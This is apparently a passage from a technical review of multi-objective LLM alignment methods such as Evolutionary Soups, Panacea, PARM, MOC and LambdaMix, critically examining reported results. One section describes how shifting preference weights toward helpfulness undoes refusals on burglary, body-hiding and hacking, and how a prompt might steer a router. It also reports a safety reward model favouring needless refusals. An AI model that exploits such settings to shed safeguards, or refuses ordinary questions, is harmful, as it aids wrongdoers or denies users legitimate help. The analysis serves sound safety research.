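Kong and colleagues removed one feature at a time on Beaver and repeated the comparison with Qwen2-7B:

| Version | Hypervolume, Llama 2 | Hypervolume, Qwen2 | Weighted sum, Llama 2 | Weighted sum, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.807 | 0.888 | 0.776 | 0.806 |
| Selection by spacing instead of hypervolume | 0.786 | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
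| Same weights at every layer | 0.654 | 0.871 | 0.750 | 0.804 |
| Gradient descent instead of evolution | 0.603 | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.797 |

Using different weights at each layer helped a great deal on Llama 2 but very little on Qwen2, where using the same weights at every layer scored within 0.002 on the weighted sum. The rankings by hypervolume and by shortfall were the same for both models, but the ranking by weighted sum and the size of the gains were not, so Kong and colleagues' claim that the result is the same for both models is only partly true. Selecting routers by hypervolume worked slightly better than an older rule that favours routers with widely spaced scores.

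The comparison with gradient descent doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because the Llama 2 figures in that row are the HoE results. In a second test, Kong and colleagues continued training the evolved routers with PPO, and some improved while others got worse. But for the weighted sum, their rule trains each router only on the objective where it already scores highest. A router with scores of 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.65 for safety would train on safety alone, so a loss of helpfulness would be little evidence against gradient descent.

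A comparison with random sampling would also help show how much crossover and mutation add to selection. If each generation adds 20 children, the search on Beaver tries only about 600 new routers, each with a million parameters, so the comparison could score 600 random routers and keep the best 20.

### Why HoE did worse here

On Beaver, HoE's solutions fell on the same curve as those of rewarded soups and decoding, a single line of compromises between the two adapters. Li and colleagues had reported that HoE beat both methods at every weighting, including on helpfulness and safety with the same base model and reward models. The two versions of HoE differ in several ways:

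| | Li and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for two objectives | Two specialised and one merged | Two specialised, with no merged adapter mentioned |
| Source of the adapters | Compressed from fine-tuned models | Trained as adapters |
| Rank | 128 to 256 | 64 |
| Where they act | All linear layers | Feed-forward layers only |
| Goal in training the router | Smallest weighted shortfall | Described as a weighted sum |

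The missing merged adapter is the most likely cause, since in Li and colleagues' tests a merged adapter improved results at balanced settings more than a router did. Kong and colleagues also set an unexplained "preference blend ratio" of 0.8 for HoE. If 80% of each mixture came straight from the preference weights, HoE would have behaved much like rewarded soups by design.

So the test suggests that a router trained by gradient descent adds little to two specialised adapters. It doesn't show that HoE as Li and colleagues built it would lose to Evolutionary Soups. Kong and colleagues ran their own method and rewarded soups three times each, but ran every other method, including HoE, only once. Their own method's results varied by only about 0.001 between runs on Beaver, but the variation in the methods run only once is unknown.

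### Scores from the same judges

The reward models that guided the search also produced the final scores. As a check, Kong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate replies to ten of the test prompts, and they report close agreement. The two sets of ratings agree on which replies are dangerous but differ on other points. One reply falsely claimed that people cannot buy weapons illegally on the dark web. The reward model gave it 0.82 for helpfulness, and Claude gave it 0.30. A search guided by that reward model would have kept a router because it produced such replies.

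The safety model also favours needless refusals. It gave a score of 0.81 to the refusal to discuss drug testing and 0.69 to the ordinary explanation, although Claude rated both completely harmless. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from refusing questions that the language model should answer.

### Undoing refusals by changing the weights

With equal weights, the model refused to say when to break into a house, but with all the weight on helpfulness, it suggested times of day when nobody would see the intruder. The same change also led it to answer questions it had refused about hiding a body and hacking a network.

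Kong and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the adapters and finished routers could choose a less safe setting with almost no effort. They therefore present the system as a research tool rather than something to deploy. Rewarded soups, which doesn't use evolutionary search, carries the same risk because a user can give the helpfulness adapter all the weight. A company that hosts the model could offer only routers that meet a minimum safety score, but it couldn't enforce that limit on people who have their own copies of the adapters and routers.

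A minimum score might not be enough even on a hosted model, because it would be an average over ordinary test prompts, while the router sets its weights from the text it is given. An attacker might find a wording that leads the router to favour the helpfulness adapter. Kong and colleagues make no claims about such prompts and recommend rechecking the routers before using them in a new setting.

### Preference Orchestrator: inferring the preferences as well

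In Evolutionary Soups, the user still says how much each objective matters. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the PMoL team) removes that step by training a small classifier to predict the preference weights from the prompt. The paper argues that people often can't say how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a particular question.

The classifier learns from existing preference data. For each prompt, several reward models score the response that annotators chose. Dividing these scores by 0.1 and applying softmax gives the classifier's target weights. If the chosen response scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the target weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

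This assumes that an objective matters more if the chosen response scores highly on it, which is often wrong. Almost any answer to a question about baking bread is harmless, so the chosen answer will probably have a high harmlessness score even though harmlessness had no influence on the choice. The classifier would then learn to put weight on harmlessness for exactly the prompts where Kong and colleagues would shift it to helpfulness. Comparing the chosen response with the rejected one would better show what mattered. The scales of the reward models matter too, because a model that tends to give higher scores will shift the weights towards its objective on most prompts.

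Liu and colleagues use the predicted weights in two ways. One version trains a model with PPO, using the classifier to weight the rewards for each prompt. The other puts preference weights in the prompt, as RiC does, and uses the classifier to suggest sensible weights during training. When the user set equal weights, the second version scored 2.10 for helpfulness and 0.57 for harmlessness, compared with 2.00 and 0.34 for RiC. This result supports using the classifier in training, but it doesn't test the weights the classifier would choose for a user.

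The PPO version won 63.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while a model trained with fixed equal weights won 44.2%. But the fixed-weight model was a weak baseline, since plain supervised fine-tuning won 48.5%. The best method without separate objectives won 62.0%.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that predicted weights outperform fixed ones. They derive a lower bound on the loss for each, and the bound is smaller for predicted weights. But the loss from predicted weights could still be larger, so the proof doesn't establish the claim.

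With the classifier, the annotators who chose the responses in the training data and the developers who picked the reward models and the softmax setting decide the balance, instead of the user. Users who disagree can supply different weights in the version that accepts them in the prompt. The PPO version has no such input, so its users have to accept the balance the classifier learned.

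## Panacea and PARM: adapters that take the preference weights as input

Evolutionary Soups gives the user at most 20 or 40 routers to choose from. Conditioning instead feeds the preference weights into the model, both during and after training, so one trained model can cover a continuous range of balances.

The idea predates its use in language models. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 design that passes the preference weights to a network as an extra input. Earlier work used hypernetworks, which take the preference weights as input and generate all the parameters of another network. A hypernetwork for a language model would have to generate billions of parameters, and even a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million.

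### Panacea: preference weights as singular values

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, found a way to condition an adapter by changing only a few numbers in each layer. They write the adapter in the form of a singular value decomposition and reserve one of its rank-1 terms for each objective. With two objectives, a layer's weights are

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + sλ₁u₉v₉ᵀ + sλ₂u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ.

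The eight terms with σ are the same for every user. The last two terms replace the singular values with the preference weights λ₁ and λ₂, each multiplied by a scale s that is learned separately for each weight matrix.

Suppose s is 0.02 and the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25. The last two singular values are then 0.015 and 0.005. If the input x gives v₉ᵀx = 2 and v₁₀ᵀx = 4, the terms for these singular values add 0.03u₉ + 0.02u₁₀ to the layer's output. Swapping the preference weights changes the addition to 0.01u₉ + 0.06u₁₀, and equal weights give 0.02u₉ + 0.04u₁₀, halfway between the two.

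Panacea's models lie on a straight line in weight space, as those of rewarded soups do, but Panacea trains points all along the line instead of only the two ends. The tradeoff is that each objective has very little capacity of its own, only a single rank-1 term per matrix.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw random preference weights, such as 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Insert them into every adapted layer.
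3. Compute the loss for each objective and combine the losses, using either linear or Tchebycheff scalarization with the same weights.
4. Update the vectors u and v, the shared singular values and the scales.

Panacea works with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues sample the extreme weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), more often than the others so that each objective's own term learns that objective.

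The learned scale proved essential. The shared singular values typically lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled preference weights would dominate them. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all produced much worse fronts.

### From two objectives to ten

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups by hypervolume (higher is better). They computed it from rewards in the reinforcement learning rows, accuracy at ranking pairs of responses in the DPO rows, and loss on example answers in the last row, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

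| Objectives | Model and training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama 1, reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| The same two and conciseness | Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
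| Ten styles of reply | Llama 3, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea's lead is large with reinforcement learning but almost disappears with DPO under linear scalarization. With Tchebycheff scalarization, Panacea scored 0.317 on Llama 1, slightly below rewarded soups, although Zhong and colleagues write that Panacea always obtained better Pareto fronts.

The rewarded soups may also have been weaker than they should have been. Zhong and colleagues averaged the two adapters' left vectors, singular values and right vectors separately, which has the same flaw as averaging A and B separately. At equal weights, this scales each adapter's own change by an eighth instead of a half. Both runs probably used the same random seed, which may have made the error smaller.

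On Llama 1, Panacea also beat 11 models, each trained separately for a different balance of the two objectives. Faulty averaging can't explain this advantage, since separate models don't need to be merged. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other.

The ten styles include humorous, philosophical, formal, concise and sycophantic. Zhong and colleagues had Llama 3 write example answers in each style and tested the trained model at 715 weightings. They describe Panacea's performance as an order of magnitude better than that of rewarded soups. But hypervolume multiplies gains across objectives, so improving each of ten scores by about 28%, measured from the reference point, is enough to increase it twelvefold. With three styles, the hypervolumes were 0.50 for Panacea and 0.29 for rewarded soups, a difference of about 20% per score. Panacea clearly still worked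 with ten objectives, but its advantage on each one grew much less than its advantage in hypervolume.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front if the adapter can reach the best possible result for every set of preference weights. They call this assumption easy to satisfy, but the main doubt about a low-rank adapter with one term per objective is whether it can satisfy it. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect a complete front in practice.

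### PARM: steering a frozen model token by token

Panacea changes the model that writes the reply. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves that model frozen and trains a second one to steer it. The second model can be much smaller, so a developer can steer a model that would be too expensive to train.

PARM is an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probability for each token serves as that token's reward. For every candidate token, the system multiplies the frozen model's probability by PARM's probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the frozen model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.3 and "Sure" 0.7. If the user favours harmlessness and PARM gives the two words 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.63. If the user favours helpfulness and PARM gives them 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to 0.10.

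An earlier system, GenARM, needs a separate reward model for each objective and weights their log-probabilities by the user's preferences. Lin and colleagues train a single reward model for all the objectives, drawing new preference weights at each training step as Panacea does. The loss for each objective resembles DPO's but has no reference model.

#### A matrix between B and A

PARM's adapter places a small square matrix between the two usual ones:

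W = W₀ + B M(λ) A.

M is an r × r matrix, where r is the rank. It has two blocks, each with half the rank. One block is the same for every user, and a linear layer computes the entries of the other from the preference weights. In the experiments, each block has a rank of 4, so the preference weights control 16 entries in each adapted matrix. Lin and colleagues also multiply the adapter by a constant.

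In plain LoRA, BA is the sum b₁a₁ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ. Each row aᵢ of A picks out one feature of the input, and the matching column bᵢ of B adds one change to the output. Panacea can strengthen or weaken each pair but can't match a feature with a different output change. With M between B and A, the adapter becomes the sum of mᵢⱼbᵢaⱼᵀ over all i and j, so rank 4 gives 16 pairings instead of four. For instance, if a₁ picks out questions about medication, one set of preference weights could connect it to a column that adds detail, and another to a column that adds a warning.

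Lin and colleagues prove that these r² pairings are independent and conclude that the form is more expressive than plain LoRA. That conclusion holds only while B and A stay fixed. For any one set of preference weights, a developer could multiply B by M to get an ordinary adapter of the same rank with the same effect. The extra freedom matters when many sets of preference weights must share the same B and A, as they do in PARM.

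#### Better control, and a smaller saving than claimed

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter PARM steered a frozen model of the same size on PKU-SafeRLHF. Besides hypervolume, Lin and colleagues report the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of the two rewards, averaged over 11 settings of the preference weights.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
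| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM, one reward model per objective | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM with Panacea's form of adapter | 101.8 | 1.62 |
| PARM without the shared block | 104.4 | 2.38 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

The version with Panacea's form of adapter shows the gain from training one reward model on both objectives. Its mean inner product was double GenARM's, but its hypervolume was only 2.5 higher. PARM's own adapter raised the hypervolume by another 11.6, and most of that gain depended on keeping a block unaffected by the preference weights. Improvements useful at every balance apparently need their own parameters in the adapter. PARM was also trained for two passes through the data, while GenARM's reward models were trained for one each, which may account for some of PARM's lead.

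The same PARM also steered a frozen model with 65 billion parameters. It still achieved a higher hypervolume than GenARM, 121.7 compared with 114.8, but by a smaller margin.

Lin and colleagues compared PARM with GenARM on three objectives, using 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. PARM had a hypervolume of 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM, and had 1.53 million trainable parameters instead of 4.59 million. It took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens, while GenARM took 48.4.

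That is a saving of about a fifth. Lin and colleagues say that using one reward model instead of several makes inference faster in proportion to the number of objectives, but this can be true only of the reward models' share of the work. Judging by the two times, the frozen model takes about 34 seconds and each reward model about five. When the reward model is as large as the frozen one, as in the main test, steering roughly doubles the computation for each reply. Panacea avoids this extra computation because a developer can add its adapter to the model's weights once the user has chosen a balance.

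### COS-DPO: the weights as a learned prefix

Ren and colleagues condition DPO on the preference weights through eight trained vectors placed in front of the prompt, which the model processes as if they were words. Small networks turn the preference weights into a mask that rescales these vectors. A rank-4 LoRA adapter learns to respond to the vectors, but it does not depend on the preference weights and is the same for every user.

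On PKU-SafeRLHF with a 7-billion-parameter model, COS-DPO reached a hypervolume of 0.1689, compared with 0.1687 for eleven separately trained models and 0.1427 for rewarded soups. COS-DPO took 2.4 hours to train in one run, the soups took 4.8 hours in two runs, and the separate models took 26 hours in eleven. Each run therefore took about 2.4 hours, so COS-DPO learned every balance in about the time needed to learn one. However, the hypervolume is calculated from the loss on held-out preference pairs, so it doesn't measure how well the model's own replies follow the preference weights.

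COS-DPO also lets the user choose how far the model moves from its starting point. DPO's loss depends on β times the change in log-probabilities, so doubling β halves the ideal change. After training, a developer can get the same effect by averaging the trained model's scores with the original model's. Ren and colleagues confirmed this on a search-ranking task.

### When the model ignores the weights

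With conditioning, one set of parameters must work for every balance of preferences. Ren and colleagues say this is harder than training for one balance and requires more expressive power. The shared parameters also receive conflicting updates from one training step to the next.

Training can produce a model that behaves the same way whatever the preference weights are. Suppose such a model has average scores J₁ and J₂ on the two preferences. Training with linear scalarization maximises the average of λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ over random weights λ₁ and λ₂. If each weight averages ½, this equals ½J₁ + ½J₂, so the model has learned to weight the two preferences equally.

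The gain from responding to the preference weights can be small. Suppose a model can reach scores of (0.7, 0.7), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) on two objectives. If the weights are uniformly random, staying at (0.7, 0.7) gives an average weighted score of 0.70, while picking the best point for each weighting gives 0.77. All of the gain comes from weightings that give one objective more than two thirds of the weight, which may explain why drawing extreme weights more often helped Panacea. The mean inner product is the same kind of average, so it is a poor test of whether a model responds to the preference weights.

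#### MOC: a penalty for missing the requested balance

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem directly with Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which writes the preference weights in front of the prompt and trains the model with PPO. MOC combines the weighted sum of rewards with a penalty that applies when the mean squared gap between the rewards and the requested weights exceeds a threshold. A model that earns the same rewards at every setting of the weights can't match all the requests, so it incurs the penalty at some of them.

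Rewards and preference weights have different scales, so MOC converts each reward r to

(r − average) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1.

This gives an average reward a value of 1. A helpfulness reward 0.4 standard deviations below average and a harmlessness reward 1.6 below therefore match a request for (0.8, 0.2) exactly. As printed, the penalty separates the settings partly by holding down the reward the user cares less about. The weighted sum pushes both rewards up. MOC sets the weight of each part using the rule from multiple-gradient descent, applied to advantages instead of full gradients, as in PAMA.

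With this shortcut, training takes about as much compute as training on a single reward. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a desktop computer with one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, using a rank-64 adapter and loading the model at 8-bit precision.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.91 | 6.10 |
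| Separate models for five balances | 9.05 | 6.77 |
| RiC | 9.26 | 6.69 |
| MOC | 10.22 | 14.18 |

MOC has the highest hypervolume on both pairs, so it did not gain control by making every reply worse. As with HoE, the advantage is much larger when humour is one of the objectives. The separate models are at a slight disadvantage because they had only five settings, while the other methods had 11.

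The evidence for better control is weaker. He and colleagues ranked each method's results by the balance they achieved and compared this ranking with the order of the requested weights. The two orders matched perfectly for MOC on both pairs, but they also did for the separate models, and for rewarded soups on humour and helpfulness. This test doesn't measure how far apart the results are, so a model that barely responds to the weights can still get a perfect score. MOC's results were spread further apart than any other method's, which is better evidence that it uses the preference weights.

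He and colleagues also tested MOC on preference weights not used in training and found no obvious decline. With two objectives, this was an easy test because the training weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so any new weight is within 0.05 of one used in training.

MOC's advantage may depend on the training setup. Karouzos and Aletras later retrained the methods with group-relative optimization on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Panacea and MOC both responded less to the preference weights than a model that read the weights from its prompt and had no such penalty. Even that model's average helpfulness varied by only 0.30 across all the settings.

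## LambdaMix: training the adapters together under changing weights

Karouzos and Aletras retrained Panacea and MOC to compare them with their own system, LambdaMix. Like rewarded soups, LambdaMix has one LoRA adapter per objective and mixes them in proportion to the user's preference weights. But it trains the adapters together, in mixtures that change with each update, rather than training each one alone. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness by 1.93 points, more than six times as much as it did for the model given the weights in its prompt.

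### The same weights mix the adapters and the rewards

For preference weights λ, a layer's weight matrix is

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) Σ λₜBₜAₜ,

where BₜAₜ is the adapter for objective t. The experiments use a rank r of 8 and an α of 128, so α/r is 16. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, the helpfulness adapter acts with a strength of 12 and the harmlessness adapter with a strength of 4.

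Each training update has four steps:

1. Take the next preference weights from a schedule.
2. Mix the adapters in those proportions and generate eight responses to each of eight prompts.
3. Score every response on both objectives and combine the scores using the same weights.
4. Update the adapters with GRPO.

Using the same weights in steps 2 and 3 ties each adapter to its objective. The training signal that reaches an adapter is proportional to its share of the mixture, so the helpfulness adapter learns most when helpfulness also dominates the reward. If training uses the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) equally often, the product of the helpfulness adapter's share and the reward weight averages 0.42 for helpfulness and 0.08 for harmlessness. If the mixture stayed at (0.5, 0.5) while the reward weights changed, both averages would be 0.25, and training would not distinguish the two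 adapters.

The design comes from PaLoRA, which Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) developed in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* for supervised training on several tasks, mostly in computer vision. PaLoRA usually trains the underlying network along with the adapters, though a fine-tuning version trains only the adapters. For images of city streets, where the tasks were to label objects and estimate depth, the adapters added 4.2% to the number of parameters. An earlier method that keeps a full copy of the network for each task added 100% and did slightly worse on all four measures. The adapters also specialised by task. On a digit-recognition test, subtracting one task's adapter instead of adding it damaged that task much more than the other.

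#### A schedule that spreads outwards

Dimitriadis and colleagues also changed how training chooses the preference weights. With random draws, training can neglect one task for several steps or jump between extremes. In their tests, random sampling sometimes reached a high hypervolume but often produced settings that were dominated by others. PaLoRA takes evenly spaced weights, raises each weight to a power that grows during training, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At power 0, every pair of weights becomes (0.5, 0.5). At power 0.5, (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25), and at power 1 it is unchanged.

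LambdaMix applies this rule to only four settings: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. The power rises from 0 to about 3.3 over 500 updates. Karouzos and Aletras describe this as introducing stronger priorities as training progresses, but under their formula most of the change happens early. By update 50, the weights for (1, 0) have already gone from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.998, 0.002).

For most of the run, about half of the updates train one adapter on one objective, much as rewarded soups does. About a quarter train both adapters at equal weights, and the rest use the random setting, which drifts towards one end. So LambdaMix gets little or no direct training at many of the settings a user might choose.

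### Putting the rewards on one scale

LambdaMix standardizes each reward before weighting it, a step it takes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which was developed at NVIDIA. GRPO scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. GDPO does this separately for each objective, adds the results using the preference weights, and standardizes the sums again over the whole batch. Ordinary GRPO adds the raw rewards before standardizing.

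To keep the example below simple, the whole batch is four responses to one prompt. The harmlessness rewards have ten times the spread of the helpfulness rewards, and the preference weights are equal. A positive final score makes a response more probable.

| Response | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Final score, raw rewards added | Final score, each reward standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
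| A | 3 | −10 | −0.27 | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| C | −1 | −30 | −1.19 | −1.10 |
| D | −3 | 10 | 0.27 | −0.55 |

The standard deviations are 2.58 for helpfulness and 25.8 for harmlessness. Response A's rewards of 3 and −10 therefore become 1.16 and −0.39, and their weighted sum is 0.39. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four sums, 0.71, gives 0.55. Without the first standardization, A's weighted sum is −3.5, which becomes −0.27.

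So if training adds the raw rewards, it discourages the most helpful response and encourages the least helpful one, even though the weights are nominally equal. Raising the weight on helpfulness hardly corrects this, because A overtakes B only when that weight exceeds 0.95, compared with 0.67 when each reward is standardized first. *Decomposer* (2026), a system that turns music into computer programs, also uses GDPO to stop high-variance rewards from dominating the others.

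Liu and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that GRPO can give a response the same score whether it passes one test or two. For example, suppose two responses are judged on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the second response 0.71 whether it passes one or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, GDPO consistently did better than GRPO.

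Standardization can't resolve a direct conflict between rewards, though. In another of their examples, the first two of three responses pass under one reward, and only the third passes under the other. They write that GDPO would still produce a training signal. But the two standardized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

Liu and colleagues also warn that preference weights can fail when one objective is much easier than the other, because the model improves on the easy one whatever the weights are. They therefore give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts the weights according to how nearly the model has mastered each objective, and is equivalent to GDPO without this adjustment. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects for correlations between the rewards. When added to GDPO, it multiplies every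 score in the batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness on four models

Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on 1,354 others, with the weight on helpfulness going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two published reward models scored the responses. These are the hypervolumes:

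| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.367 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Panacea | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| MOC | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.440 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| HoE | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| Five separate GDPO models | 0.463 | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
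| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

LambdaMix has the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models. On the two larger ones, every setting of every other method is dominated by at least one LambdaMix setting.

Spans (the range of each objective's average score) and reversals (falls in that average when the objective's weight rises) show how well the control works. The 11 settings form ten pairs of neighbours, so a method that ignored the weights would have about five reversals by chance. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were as follows:

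| Method | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Helpfulness reversals | Harmlessness reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5 | 5 |
| MOC | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6 | 4 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3 | 2 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3 | 1 |
| HoE | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5 | 3 |
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 | 0 |

Average scores can follow the weights even when the scores of individual replies don't. When a user asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the LambdaMix model refused with all the weight on harmlessness, and its reply scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how shops create false urgency and called the practice unethical, and the harmlessness score fell to 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described misleading discounts, also with an ethical caveat, and the harmlessness score rose to 7.8.

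#### Where HoE did better

On Olmo 3 7B, HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix and wider spans (6.11 versus 3.74 for helpfulness and 6.64 versus 4.94 for harmlessness). The LambdaMix abstract reports a lead over all conditioned and merging methods on all four models, which is correct only because the paper classes HoE as a routing method.

Olmo started with a much lower hypervolume than the Qwen models, so it had more room to improve. HoE may have benefited from longer training, since its three runs generated 96,000 training responses in total, while LambdaMix's single run generated 32,000.

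The results are also relevant to the doubts that Kong and colleagues' tests raised about HoE's routers. Here HoE routed between two adapters and a merged version of them, and it beat rewarded soups made from the same two adapters on all four models. It led by only about 0.02 on the Qwen models and by 0.16 on Olmo. The comparison does not separate the effect of routing from that of the extra training.

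### How much comes from changing the weights

At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, beating all ten separately trained models (five using GRPO and five using GDPO) on both. Some of those ten were trained on helpfulness alone and should normally have been more helpful than a model balancing both objectives, so the separate models may not have scored as well as they could have.

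Karouzos and Aletras trained three more versions on the same model to find out what changing the weights contributes. One varied only the adapter mixture, another varied only the reward weights, and the third kept both at (0.5, 0.5). They tested each version at the same 11 mixtures.

| Version | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix, both vary | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
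| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither varies | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Nearly all of the user's control therefore depends on varying the mixture and the reward weights together, as the calculation with three settings suggests. This is the strongest evidence for LambdaMix's central idea, because the versions compared have the same architecture, starting values, data and training budget. The pattern was the same on the mathematics and rewriting tasks.

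The hypervolumes are harder to interpret because the version that never varied its weights already scored 0.820, higher than any rival method on this model. About half of LambdaMix's 0.098 lead over the prompt-based model therefore did not come from changing the weights.

That version is close to an ordinary GDPO model trained at equal weights, but has two adapters instead of one. The GDPO model's scores of 5.04 and 7.75 give a hypervolume of only 0.726 on their own. The extra adapter or the starting values, or both, could explain the difference. Karouzos and Aletras initialize the entries of LambdaMix's A matrices between −0.35 and 0.35, but don't say how they initialize those of the separate models. A larger A makes each change to B affect the output more, so the adapter can learn faster at the same learning rate. Testing a separate model with two adapters and the same starting values would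 have settled the question.

#### The rival methods are adaptations

Karouzos and Aletras adapted Panacea, MOC and HoE to group-relative training and gave them adapters of about the same rank as LambdaMix's. This removes differences in the training algorithm, but the results may not reflect how the original systems perform. Panacea, for example, hardly improved on the untrained models.

Its starting values may explain this. The adapted version sets Panacea's shared singular values and its preference scale to zero and trains them at a learning rate of 0.000001. The optimizer normally changes a value by at most about the learning rate per step, so after 500 steps these values could have reached only about 0.0005. The preference terms would so have had almost no effect on the output, whatever the user asked for.

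MOC also scored below the untrained model on both Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, which suggests that its adaptation didn't work well either. These results are therefore only weak evidence against the two designs. Karouzos and Aletras also didn't test Bone Soups, RiC or Evolutionary Soups, and they report no repeated runs for any method.

### Mathematics and rewriting

The second task combines grade-school mathematics problems with instructions about the form of the answer. Each problem comes with two of seven constraints, such as using at most 40 words, avoiding commas or writing the whole response as a JSON object. The two objectives are to answer correctly and to follow the constraints. Much of the conflict between these objectives is about format, because the prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer inside special tags.

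The third task is to rewrite synthetic online comments so that they keep their wording but reveal less about the writer's age, occupation or other attributes. A word-overlap score measures how much of the wording is kept, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judges whether the attribute is still apparent.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without standardizing each reward | HoE | Best other method |
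|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.451 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.581 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.441 |

On mathematics, LambdaMix again led on the Qwen models and lost to HoE on Olmo. On the largest model, as the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, accuracy increased from 47% to 95% and compliance fell from 98% to 75%, with no reversals. HoE had a wider accuracy range on that model, 77 percentage points compared with 48, but the extra range was at low accuracies that few users would want.

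The rewriting results are less convincing. On Qwen3.5-9B, standard LambdaMix scored below HoE, all the merging methods, both sets of separate models and even Panacea. The version that doesn't standardize each reward came first, but choosing it after seeing the test scores gives it an advantage. The test also has only 111 comments. Karouzos and Aletras report that on the larger model this version beat a GRPO model on both objectives, but it hid the attribute in only one more comment, 51 (45.95%) compared with 50 (45.05%).

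#### When standardizing makes things worse

Standardizing each reward raised the hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness by 0.02 to 0.06 on all four models. It helped on only two of the four models in mathematics and on neither model in rewriting.

Standardization can do harm when the rewards already share a scale. Suppose four of eight responses to a problem have the right answer, and seven satisfy both constraints while the eighth satisfies only one. A wrong answer scores 0.5 below the average for correctness, and a missed constraint scores 0.44 below the average for compliance, so the two count about equally. After standardization, these differences become −0.94 and −2.47. The missed constraint then counts more than twice as much as a wrong answer, because the other responses all complied.

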